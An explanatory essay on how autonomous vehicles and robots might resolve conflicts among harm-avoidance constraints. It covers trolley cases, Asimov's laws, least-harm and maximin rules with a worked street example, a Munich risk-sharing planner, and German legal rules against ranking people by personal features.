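# When every action injures someone: how autonomous machines should resolve conflicts among harm-avoidance constraints

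## Situations in which no available action is harmless

Autonomous machines that act near people usually operate under a harm-avoidance constraint, a rule that requires them not to injure people or not to let them come to harm. Most of the time, a machine can obey this rule because at least one safe action is available. In a dilemma case, every available action injures someone or puts someone at serious risk.

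The usual examples involve automated vehicles, which do all the driving while their system is on. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a car on a two-lane bridge with a bus swerving into its path from the other lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Human drivers have little control in such a moment, but software may have more. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, take the matter seriously for this reason. They expect that automated vehicles will inevitably meet accidents in which some harm is unavoidable, and that the vehicles might then be able to steer the harm towards one person or another. If they can, the people who build the software decide part of the outcome in advance, whether or not they intend to.

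### The tram driver and the surgeon

The philosophical discussion began with Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which examined a Catholic doctrine that one may sometimes cause a death one merely foresees, but may not aim at it. To test the doctrine, Foot compared cases in which similar numbers of lives are at stake but the verdicts differ. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one, and anyone on the track he takes will die. In another, doctors could save several dangerously ill people by killing one person and using his body for "spare parts" or to make a serum. Foot thought that the driver should plainly steer towards the one man, and that the doctors plainly may not kill.

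The cases are now called Trolley Driver and Transplant, the names Thomson (1985) gave them in *The Trolley Problem*. Thomson also wrote the best-known version of Transplant, in which a surgeon has five patients. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up but declines when the surgeon asks for his organs.

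Foot explained the difference by separating negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, which are duties to aid them. The tram driver owes a negative duty to the five and another to the one. He cannot keep both, so he should, in her words, "do the least injury he can". The surgeon owes the young man a negative duty but owes the five patients only a positive one, and negative duties are generally stricter. To show that the surgeon's intention does not explain the difference, Foot added a case in which a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas still seems wrong even though the sixth death would be a side effect, and this is hard to explain using the doctrine of double effect, which she was testing.

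Thomson found a weakness in Foot's explanation by moving the decision from the driver to a bystander. Suppose the driver has fainted and a bystander stands next to the switch. If the bystander throws it, he kills one person. If he leaves it alone, he lets five people die. A principle that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to throw the switch, but Thomson thought that he may throw it. She concluded that "kill" and "let die" are too blunt to explain these verdicts.

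A machine can be in the position of either the tram driver or the bystander. A car heading towards a group of people is like the driver. Keeling describes a case in which the car is like the bystander. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and the car can either brake and let him skid into the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving the crowd. Keeling assumes that the car may brake, even though more people die. If that is right, "cause the least harm" cannot be the machine's only instruction. The driver's case is less contested, since Foot and Thomson agree that someone who will kill people whichever way he steers may steer towards the smaller number.

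Both also assume that the outcomes are certain. Foot remarked that in real life the man on the track might manage to cling to the side of the tunnel while the tram went by, but she deliberately set that uncertainty aside to test the principle. Here, a trolley case means an imagined dilemma case of this kind, with two options whose outcomes are certain. In dilemma cases on a road, the outcomes are rarely that certain.

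### Asimov's First Law and the null action

Both of Foot's duties appear in the first of three laws for fictional robots that Isaac Asimov had laid down twenty-five years earlier, in *Runaround* (1942). The First Law contains a negative duty, that "a robot may not injure a human being", and a positive duty, that it may not, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". It gives the two duties the same rank.

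The second clause can make the law impossible to obey. If two swimmers are in trouble at opposite ends of a beach, a robot that can reach only one of them in time will allow the other to come to harm, or both if it stands still. This would be true even of a more intelligent robot in perfect working order.

A list of pure prohibitions behaves differently. Let A be the set of actions open to the machine at some moment, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be the sets of actions that each rule forbids. The machine can obey all the rules as long as some action in A lies outside every F. Now suppose that A contains a null action, which means doing nothing, or refusing, where that option satisfies every prohibition. Then there is always at least one permitted action, however many prohibitions the designers add. An inaction clause removes the guarantee, because it forbids the null action itself whenever the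 machine could help somebody in danger. (Philosophers have a formal logic for conflicts of duty like this one.)

For decades the point had no engineering use. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists in 2009 said they could not build in Asimov's laws because the laws are in English and nobody knew how to program that. Engineers can now give written rules to the language model that directs a robot. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose tasks for office robots. The system's first rule repeats the first clause of Asimov's First Law word for word. The designers left out the part about inaction, citing their robots' limited agency. They could rely on inaction doing little harm. The model can reject a task, as it does with "pick person" in the worked examples;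 a robot pauses when the force on its joints passes a threshold; and a supervisor can press an emergency stop.

The same reasoning appears in Anthropic's published guidance for its language model Claude, which includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as seriously helping people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic notes that Claude can always comply with the whole list, since "the null action of refusal" is compatible with every item. The list forbids Claude to assist in a bioweapons attack but does not direct it to prevent one, even when prevention would plainly be better. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation and accepts it for the sake of predictability. It also warns that refusal has downsides of its own, so the null action satisfies the prohibitions without being harmless.

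Asimov described a further gap in a later story, "Little Lost Robot", in which some robots have only the first clause of the First Law, the ban on injuring humans. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight injures nobody if the robot catches it, and failing to catch it is only inaction, so the person is crushed without the robot breaking its rule. But a machine is at fault for doing nothing when it created the danger itself.

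### Why a moving car has no null action

If the software in a moving car sends no further commands, the car keeps rolling towards whatever is in front of it. Thomson made the same observation about the tram driver, who kills the five if he drives into them, even though he is "just sitting there, doing nothing". Braking is the closest a car can come to refusing to act, but the car can still hit someone before it stops. Stopping partway through a task can also cause harm when the machine is a language model. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through.

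*Inevitable collision states*, by Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama, defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle, no matter what path it follows. The definition takes into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. Steven LaValle's textbook on planning gives a simple example in the section *The region of inevitable collision*: a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall, can no longer stop or turn in time to avoid a crash. At low speed, the set of such states is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows dramatically as speed rises.

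An inevitable collision state need not be a dilemma case, since an empty vehicle may hit a wall and injure no one. But the concept shows that prevention has to happen before the robot enters such a state, because a robot that never enters one never has to choose what to hit. Fraichard and Asama apply the idea to planning motions that stay safe even when an unexpected obstacle appears beyond the range of the sensors. However, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, point out that among many moving people the set of inevitable collision states is often so large that a robot avoiding all of them must stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of collision and let the robot proceed if its users accept a certain level of risk.

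That change illustrates the distinction between hard and soft constraints, which is central to much of the subject. A hard constraint rules out any action that breaks it, whatever else the action offers. Anthropic describes its own hard constraints this way, as filters on the acceptable actions rather than items to weigh. A soft constraint adds a penalty to any action that violates it, and other considerations can outweigh that penalty. "Never enter an inevitable collision state" is a hard constraint. Designers who tolerate some risk of collision so that the robot can cross the room are treating safety as a soft constraint, because they weigh it against progress.

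When every option injures someone, a hard constraint against injury rules them all out and leaves the machine without an answer. A soft constraint still ranks the options, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the result may be absurd. *Runaround* is a story about weighing that fails. Two engineers on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool in a dangerous area. The Second Law, obedience, ranks above the Third, self-preservation, and a strict ranking would have sent the robot straight in. But this robot has an unusually strong Third Law, and the order pulls it towards the pool while the danger pushes it away, so it runs in circles. As Sermanet and colleagues retell it, the robot stops circling only when a man walks into danger and the First Law, which protects humans, overrides everything else.

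### A street example

The following case and its probabilities are invented. The case is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows clearly where the main views disagree.

An automated car with one passenger is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s, when a pedestrian steps into its lane 12 m ahead. There is a cyclist on the left and a wall on the right. The system takes 0.2 s to react, and in that time the car covers 2.78 m, which leaves 9.22 m. It can brake at 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop from its present speed v at deceleration a is

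v² / 2a = 13.89² / 16 ≈ 12.1 m,

so it is nearly 3 m short. Its speed when it reaches the pedestrian is

√(13.89² − 2 × 8 × 9.22) ≈ 6.7 m/s,

or about 24 km/h. The car can brake in a straight line, or it can steer to either side. Each option gives each person a different chance of serious injury:

| Option | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |
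| B: steer left | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C: steer right into a wall | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 |

Every row of the table puts somebody at serious risk, so this is a dilemma case. A fourth possibility, sending no command, would take the car into the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h. The case differs from a trolley case because there are three options and the table gives chances rather than certain deaths. It may not be an inevitable collision state in the strict sense, since a car that steers left might pass between the pedestrian and the cyclist without touching either. The dilemma also depends heavily on speed, and would not arise at 44 km/h, because the same car, with the same reaction time and brakes, would stop in just under 12 m.

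Foot's advice to the tram driver does not settle this case. Her driver compared five deaths with one. Here each option mainly endangers a single person, and "the least injury" could mean either the smallest total risk or the smallest risk to whoever is most endangered. The car is already heading for the pedestrian, it endangers the cyclist only if it turns left, and the passenger chose to ride in it. People disagree about whether these differences should affect the choice.

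Writers disagree about what the car should do. Proposals include causing the least harm, spreading risk fairly and following legal rules that forbid ranking people. Some writers doubt that the question deserves much attention. Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to face such a dilemma, while a car fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control needed to choose. Keeling replies that imagined cases can reveal which features of an action matter morally even if no car ever meets them, much as the ideal gas law is useful although no gas is ideal. Basl and Behrends call people who would program cars based on verdicts about trolley cases optimists, and people who think this is a mistake pessimists. Writers also disagree about whether engineers, legislators or the public should decide. The Moral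 Machine website collected the public's judgments on invented crashes.

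## Comparing amounts of harm: least total injury or fair shares of risk

The simplest answer to a dilemma case is to choose the action that does the least harm. A machine rarely knows what its actions will lead to, so it has to compare expected harm. Let pᵢ(a) be the chance that action a injures person i, and let hᵢ(a) measure how bad that injury would be. The least-harm rule selects the action for which the sum

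p₁(a)h₁(a) + p₂(a)h₂(a) + …

is smallest. In the street example, where a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead of the car, every injury is equally serious, so the sum is just the total of the probabilities in each row. It comes to 0.31 for braking straight, 0.27 for steering left towards the cyclist and 0.24 for steering into the wall. The rule therefore picks the wall, and nearly all of the remaining risk falls on the passenger.

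### The case for causing the least harm

The rule comes from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. Its defenders stress that it is impartial, since an injury counts the same whoever suffers it, and the passenger gets no extra weight for having bought the car. They can also argue that it leads to fewer injuries. In a hundred cases like the street example, about 31 people would be seriously injured if every car braked straight, compared with about 24 if every car steered into the wall.

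A second argument appeals to self-interest. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, and they don't know which they will be when a car has to choose, so a rule that lowers the total risk also lowers their own. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* uses similar reasoning to defend the introduction of automated vehicles as a whole. Whether a safety feature is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision, not on how things turn out. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, a friend who recommends the plane gives good advice even if that plane crashes. The argument is weaker for people who rarely switch between the two roles, since someone who drives everywhere would be safer if cars protected their passengers first.

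In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan tested whether people accept the rule when it disadvantages them. They ran six online surveys of US residents between June and November 2015, paying each participant 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Respondents approved of the rule in principle. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% on average approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives at stake.

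Respondents were less favorable to sacrificing passengers when asked about cars they would buy themselves. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with another person, such as a family member. They still rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do so was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. An algorithm that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

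Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone wants others to follow a rule that they are tempted to avoid themselves. A law could remove the temptation by requiring all cars to minimise casualties, but the last two surveys found little support for one. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average agreement with legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. If automated cars are safer overall, a law that puts buyers off could cause more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevents in dilemma cases.

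These were stated intentions about a product nobody could yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a new public issue. In their scenarios, every death was also certain. People may react differently to a car that, once in many lifetimes, exposes them to a 22% chance of injury.

People were more willing to sacrifice themselves in a virtual-reality experiment. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) describes a mountain road on which drivers could spare the people in one lane only by driving into a chasm in the other. About half of the participants were consistently willing to do this to save one person, and a model fitted to all the decisions predicted consistent self-sacrifice when it would save five or more people. Because the participants faced no real danger, the experiment is weak evidence about what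 people would accept from their own cars.

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". In the street example, a car that minimized only its passenger's risk would brake straight, which gives the passenger a 0.01 chance of injury but has the highest total risk of the three options.

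### What the total leaves out

Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The crash would kill the helmeted rider with probability 0.3 and the other rider with probability 0.6 (the figures are invented). Under the least-harm rule, the car always hits the helmeted rider because he is more likely to survive. The helmet objection is that this rule makes him the target because he took more care.

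With these figures, riders would be mistaken to stop wearing helmets, as people sometimes predict they would. Let c be a rider's rate of ordinary crashes, and let s be the rate at which a car must choose between hitting him and hitting a rider who makes the opposite choice about wearing a helmet. With a helmet, his rate of fatal crashes is 0.3c + 0.3s. Without one it is 0.6c, since the car always hits the other rider. A helmet therefore lowers his rate of fatal crashes as long as s is smaller than c, and choices between two motorcyclists are surely much rarer than all other motorcycle crashes. The complaint of unfairness remains, since it does not depend on anyone changing his behaviour.

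In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek objected to adding up different people's harms at all. He imagined having a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. He argued that the five deaths do not add up to a greater loss for anyone, because each person would lose only his own life. Likewise, nobody in the street example bears the total risk of 0.27 when the car steers left. The cyclist bears 0.20, the pedestrian 0.05 and the passenger 0.02.

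Taurek is right that nobody experiences the total, but it can still be used to predict how many people will be injured. Over a hundred such cases, cars that steer left injure three more people than cars that steer into the wall. Another reply to Taurek doesn't rely on totals. If two people's claims to be saved balance exactly and a third person then joins one side, a coin toss treats her as though she were not there. She can object that her life has made no difference to the decision.

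In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a car that only minimises harm must ram him. Keeling finds this too demanding. He uses the case against a claim by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling reads this as the view that only harm affects what a car may do, which is stronger than what they claimed. The case does count against the stronger view, at least for anyone who shares his judgment that the car may brake instead. He explains that judgment by the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

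A defender of the rule can respond by changing what the machine counts. In the standard model of decisions under risk that Keeling sets out, the car assigns a degree of belief cr(ω) to each way the world might be and a value u(x) to each outcome, and chooses the action with the largest sum of cr(ω)u(x). The description of an outcome can include whether the car killed somebody or let him die, so u can make killing worse. If u makes it bad enough, the car brakes for the motorcyclist. But the car then no longer minimises injuries, and its designers have to decide how many deaths it allows are as bad as one death it causes.

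### Protecting the worst-placed person

The least-harm rule counts a risk of 0.20 for one person as equal to a risk of 0.02 for each of ten people. Many people think the second is fairer, and some philosophers have proposed rules that take into account how a machine distributes risk. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, bases his on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they would have, would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. Leben thinks that morality developed to solve problems of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that maximin solves them better than its rivals.

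In a collision, the algorithm estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, finds the lowest chance for each action, and picks the action for which this lowest chance is highest. Applied to the risks of serious injury in the street example, the same method picks the action for which the highest risk to any one person is smallest.

| Option | Total risk | Highest individual risk | Passenger's risk |
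|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake straight | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| B: steer left | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C: steer right into a wall | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Under maximin the car chooses B, under the least-harm rule it chooses C, and if it protects only its passenger it chooses A. B endangers the cyclist, who was in no danger until the car turned, and neither maximin nor the least-harm rule gives any weight to that. Someone who thinks a machine should not redirect danger onto an uninvolved person has to reject B whatever the numbers are.

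Leben has changed his rule for ties, in which two actions have the same lowest value. In his first version, the car disregarded every instance of the tied value and compared what was left. In a choice between one death and five, nothing was left to separate the options, so the car would choose at random, as Taurek would. The later version, leximin, disregards only one instance of the tied value at a time. Setting aside one death on each side leaves four deaths on one side and none on the other, so the car saves the five.

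He changed the theory because the first version could rank two outcomes as equally good when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. For example, it treats benefits of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) to three people as equally good, although the second person does better under (1, 2, 2). He also accepts the argument that people whose fates a rule lumps together can complain that it ignores them. His theory now considers how many people are harmed, but only when comparing harms of equal size.

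Exact ties will be rare when the car works with estimated probabilities, so the number of people harmed will seldom affect the choice. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes, it hits the pedestrians, who each have a 0.05 chance of surviving. If it swerves, it hits a wall, and the passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The lowest chance is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so it brakes and hits the pedestrians. If those two figures were reversed, it would swerve.

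On average, 1.19 of the five people survive if the car brakes, and 3.97 survive if it swerves. Braking, as maximin requires, raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but results in almost three more deaths on average.

The example also casts doubt on the argument from the veil of ignorance. A self-interested person who had an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves. Such a person seems to have little reason to agree to braking. People regularly accept a tiny chance of something terrible in return for a modest benefit, as when they drive to the shops. Leben replies that the veil should hide nearly everything, and that benefits to others should not outweigh one person's terrible loss. He adds that any rule will give counterintuitive results somewhere if a machine follows it consistently.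 That is true, but it doesn't show that we should accept these results.

Maximin is open to the earlier objections too. It also has the car hit the motorcyclist with the helmet, since hitting the other rider would leave somebody with a 0.6 chance of dying. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Leben answers the worry about incentives by saying such cases are too rare to make carelessness worthwhile. Leximin also has the car ram the skidding motorcyclist. Somebody dies whatever the car does, so leximin disregards one death from each option and compares the rest, and more deaths remain in the crowd.

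One of Keeling's two practical objections to Leben's algorithm is that the car may be unable to determine even how many people are in the collision, let alone their chances of survival. In the street example, maximin would switch from B to C if the cyclist's risk were 0.23 instead of 0.20. The least-harm rule is almost as sensitive to errors, since it would switch from C to B if the passenger's risk in hitting the wall were 0.26 instead of 0.22. Estimates made in a fraction of a second could easily be wrong by that much.

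The second objection is that the algorithm needs explicit rules, while the software in automated vehicles relies largely on neural networks that learn from data. This seems less serious, because a network can predict where people will go and a written formula can then compare the options. Leben describes such a system, which estimates the harm to each person from relative speed, angle, protection, size and age, then steers the car most strongly away from the paths that would be worst for any one person. Using age conflicts with some official guidance. Leben predicts that over millions of trips a least-harm car would have fewer collisions in total, while a maximin car might have fewer fatal ones, and he suggests testing this in simulation.

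### Risk across a whole fleet

Both rules apply outside emergencies too, as the transport researcher Noah Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016). Unlike in a trolley case, a car on the road constantly chooses among actions that carry small risks of different sizes for different people, and engineers already have methods for managing such risks. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* adds that ethicists who discuss unavoidable collisions assume that a crash is certain and argue only about its severity, while engineers focus on reducing its probability. Every ordinary manoeuvre changes both, and so moves risk from some road users to others.

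Suppose an automated car has a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving 20 cm to the right lowers its passenger's chance of dying during the manoeuvre from three in a billion to two in a billion, and raises the cyclist's from three in a billion to five in a billion. Nobody would notice the difference on a single trip, but if a fleet passes cyclists this way ten billion times a year, the change in lane position saves ten passengers and kills twenty more cyclists. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call the statistical trolley in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A bull bar is a metal frame on the front of some cars that protects the vehicle and makes a collision worse for a pedestrian.

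The least-harm rule and maximin agree here. Moving over raises both the total risk and the highest individual risk, so under either rule the car stays where it is. Only a car programmed to put its passenger first would move over. No one has to pick a victim, and no single crash would reveal the policy, although the policy would show up in accident statistics.

Cars make enough journeys for such shifts to matter. Leben notes that drivers in the United States covered about three trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes. Cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000 fatal crashes a year over the same distance, and small differences in how they steered and braked would affect who died.

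### A planner that shares out risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, turned this approach into working software in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023). Their planner combines the least-harm rule with several principles of fairness and runs continuously, in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies.

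At each moment the planner generates many possible paths for the car. For every path it estimates the risk R to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm, H, is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how sharply the crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

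Δv = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle of collision. In the street example, a car that brakes straight reaches the pedestrian at 6.7 m/s. If the car weighs 1,500 kg and the pedestrian weighs 75 kg and is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 6.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.3 m/s. That is much of the reason why people on foot fare worse. Geisslinger and colleagues then used US crash records to estimate how likely a given change of speed is to cause a serious injury, with separate estimates for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender and other personal features.

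Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path is excluded from the top level if its risk exceeds a maximum acceptable risk. The planner always chooses a path from the highest level available, so it exceeds the maximum only when it has no alternative. For example, a car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would be too risky. The maximum cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move.

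Finally, the planner gives each remaining path a cost and takes the cheapest. In normal driving the cost combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid path is left, the planner considers risk alone. The risk cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where the w's are weights that somebody has to choose. J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, so it stands for the least-harm rule. J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of people, and it penalises unequal shares. J_M is the worst harm that could befall anyone, raised to a power of at least 1. J_R lowers the weight of risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

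Leben's maximin algorithm compares chances of survival, whereas J_M measures how bad a collision would be, regardless of how likely it is. An unlikely but terrible crash can therefore count against a path as much as an equally severe crash that is likely, so J_M works better as one term among several than as a rule on its own.

The first two terms are enough to show how the planner would treat the street example. For the three options, J_B is 0.103, 0.090 and 0.080, and J_E is 0.200, 0.120 and 0.147. With equal weights the sums are 0.303, 0.210 and 0.227, so the planner steers left, as maximin does. If equality has no weight, the planner steers into the wall. It switches to steering left when the weight on equality reaches three eighths of the weight on average risk.

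Responsibility can change the answer again. Suppose the pedestrian stepped out illegally and the car follows the least-harm rule but discounts the pedestrian's risk. Once the discount exceeds a quarter, braking straight has the lowest total. Geisslinger and colleagues never allow a full discount, because the car would ignore that person's risk entirely. They also concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

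The ethical planner was tested in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some built to be dangerous, on city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. It was compared with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group relative to the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one put slightly more risk on its own car and much less on pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because a crash does them more harm.

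The crashes that occurred in the simulations broadly fitted the same pattern, but total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The tests therefore show that the planner moves estimated risk in the intended direction, but they are weaker evidence that it reduces injuries. They also left out the responsibility term, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. The university's news service reported in February 2023 that the software had so far run only in simulation and that road tests would follow in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM 2023).

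All the tests used equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues offer only as an example. They leave the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a consensus among road users, and suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different settings.

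## Legal rules that forbid ranking people

Lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have ruled out weighting injuries by age, although the mathematics of Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would allow it, for example by counting an injury to a child twice as much as an injury to a pensioner. The legal provisions limit the factors a car may use to choose an action, but mostly do not specify which way it should steer in a dilemma case. Above all, they exclude personal features, which are traits of the people at risk, such as age, gender, fitness or social status.

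### The argument from equal dignity

Rules of this kind owe much to Immanuel Kant, who argued that a person has dignity rather than a price, and so cannot be replaced by something of equal value. The first article of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, makes human dignity inviolable. Its drafters wrote it four years after the fall of the Nazi government, which had graded human lives by their worth and murdered people it ranked lowest.

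The argument is especially strong against software. A driver who swerves away from a child makes one split-second decision, whereas a company that programs its cars to protect younger people before older ones sets a policy that all of those cars follow on every street. A woman of 75 then has less protection than her grandson each time they cross the road together, even if no car ever has to choose between them. Without disputing the calculations behind the policy, she can object that a company, with the state's approval, has ranked her below other people because of her age, which she cannot change.

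Defenders of age as a criterion can argue that everyone is young once, so the policy treats people alike over a whole life. Surveys also find that many people would spare the young. But people who are already 75 when the policy starts would face greater risk under it without ever having had its protection when they were young. The argument also fails for gender and disability, because people do not all pass through them as they pass through youth and old age.

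Equal dignity gives less support to a ban on counting people than to a ban on ranking them. A car that steers towards one person to avoid five can still give all six lives equal weight, and the five could object if it ignored their number. This point has caused difficulty in German law.

### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would avert the danger. President Horst Köhler signed the act but urged the country's highest court to review it (DW, *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes*, 2006). The legal scholar Oliver Lepsius describes the issue as whether the state may weigh the lives of people in the plane against those of people in the target area.

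In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the power to shoot down a hijacked plane was incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity where it affected innocent people on board. The court reasoned that the passengers and crew are already helpless, and that a state which kills them to save others treats them as mere objects of its rescue operation.

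Supporters of the act had argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life however little time it has left. It dismissed as unrealistic the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down in such an emergency. It added that officials would have to decide quickly, on incomplete information about events in the cockpit, and so might kill people who would otherwise have survived. The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution permits.

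The court held, however, that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate their dignity, because the state would be holding them to the consequences of their own choices. It still struck down the whole provision because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

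The judgment applies only partly to cars. A pilot who fires at an airliner kills particular people whom the state has already located, whereas an engineer writing software does not know who will be in the crash. The pilot also introduces a new threat, while a car in a dilemma case is often already heading for somebody, like Foot's tram. Both differences make it easier to defend software that reduces the number of injuries. They do not make it easier to defend ranking people by age, because the designer knows in advance which age group the ranking will disfavor.

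### Three German rules and one German statute

In July 2016 the German government asked an ethics commission led by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, to draw up principles for automated and connected driving. The commission published twenty rules in 2017, and rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with unavoidable harm.

Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority once a hazard has become unavoidable. Designers must program the car, where technically feasible, to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Few would dispute the general idea, but a literal reading would require the car to run over a dog to spare its passenger a tiny risk of a bruise.

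Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission concluded that these depend so much on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, that no one can standardise an answer or program one that is ethically beyond question. This view has roots in an older discussion among German criminal lawyers. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who cannot stop in time and will kill somebody whether he drives straight on or steers left or right. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon away from a passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Both thought the law should not hold such a person guilty.

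The commission accepted that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges the driver afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, and the commission saw no ready way to turn such judgments into instructions written beforehand. This is a good reason not to copy criminal law into software, but it leaves the car without instructions for dilemma cases. If the designers write no rule for them, the car will still brake or steer according to its general settings, and the designers may never have considered whether those settings suit a choice between people.

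Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but states that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These two statements are hard to reconcile, since a program that steers towards one person instead of five reduces injuries by offsetting one victim against five.

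In its discussion of the rules, the commission compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the general risk even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. On this view, a program that minimises injuries could be acceptable if it lowered every road user's risk equally. That condition is hard to meet, because such a program would lower the risk more for people who usually walk in groups than for people who usually walk alone. The commission admitted that it had not reached full agreement and called for further study.

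The last sentence of rule 9 adds that people involved in creating a mobility risk "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Neither the least-harm rule nor maximin offers this protection. This distinction between involved and non-involved parties resembles the court's distinction between hijackers and passengers, but a commuter in an automated taxi, unlike a hijacker, has done nothing wrong and has only chosen a form of transport that endangers others.

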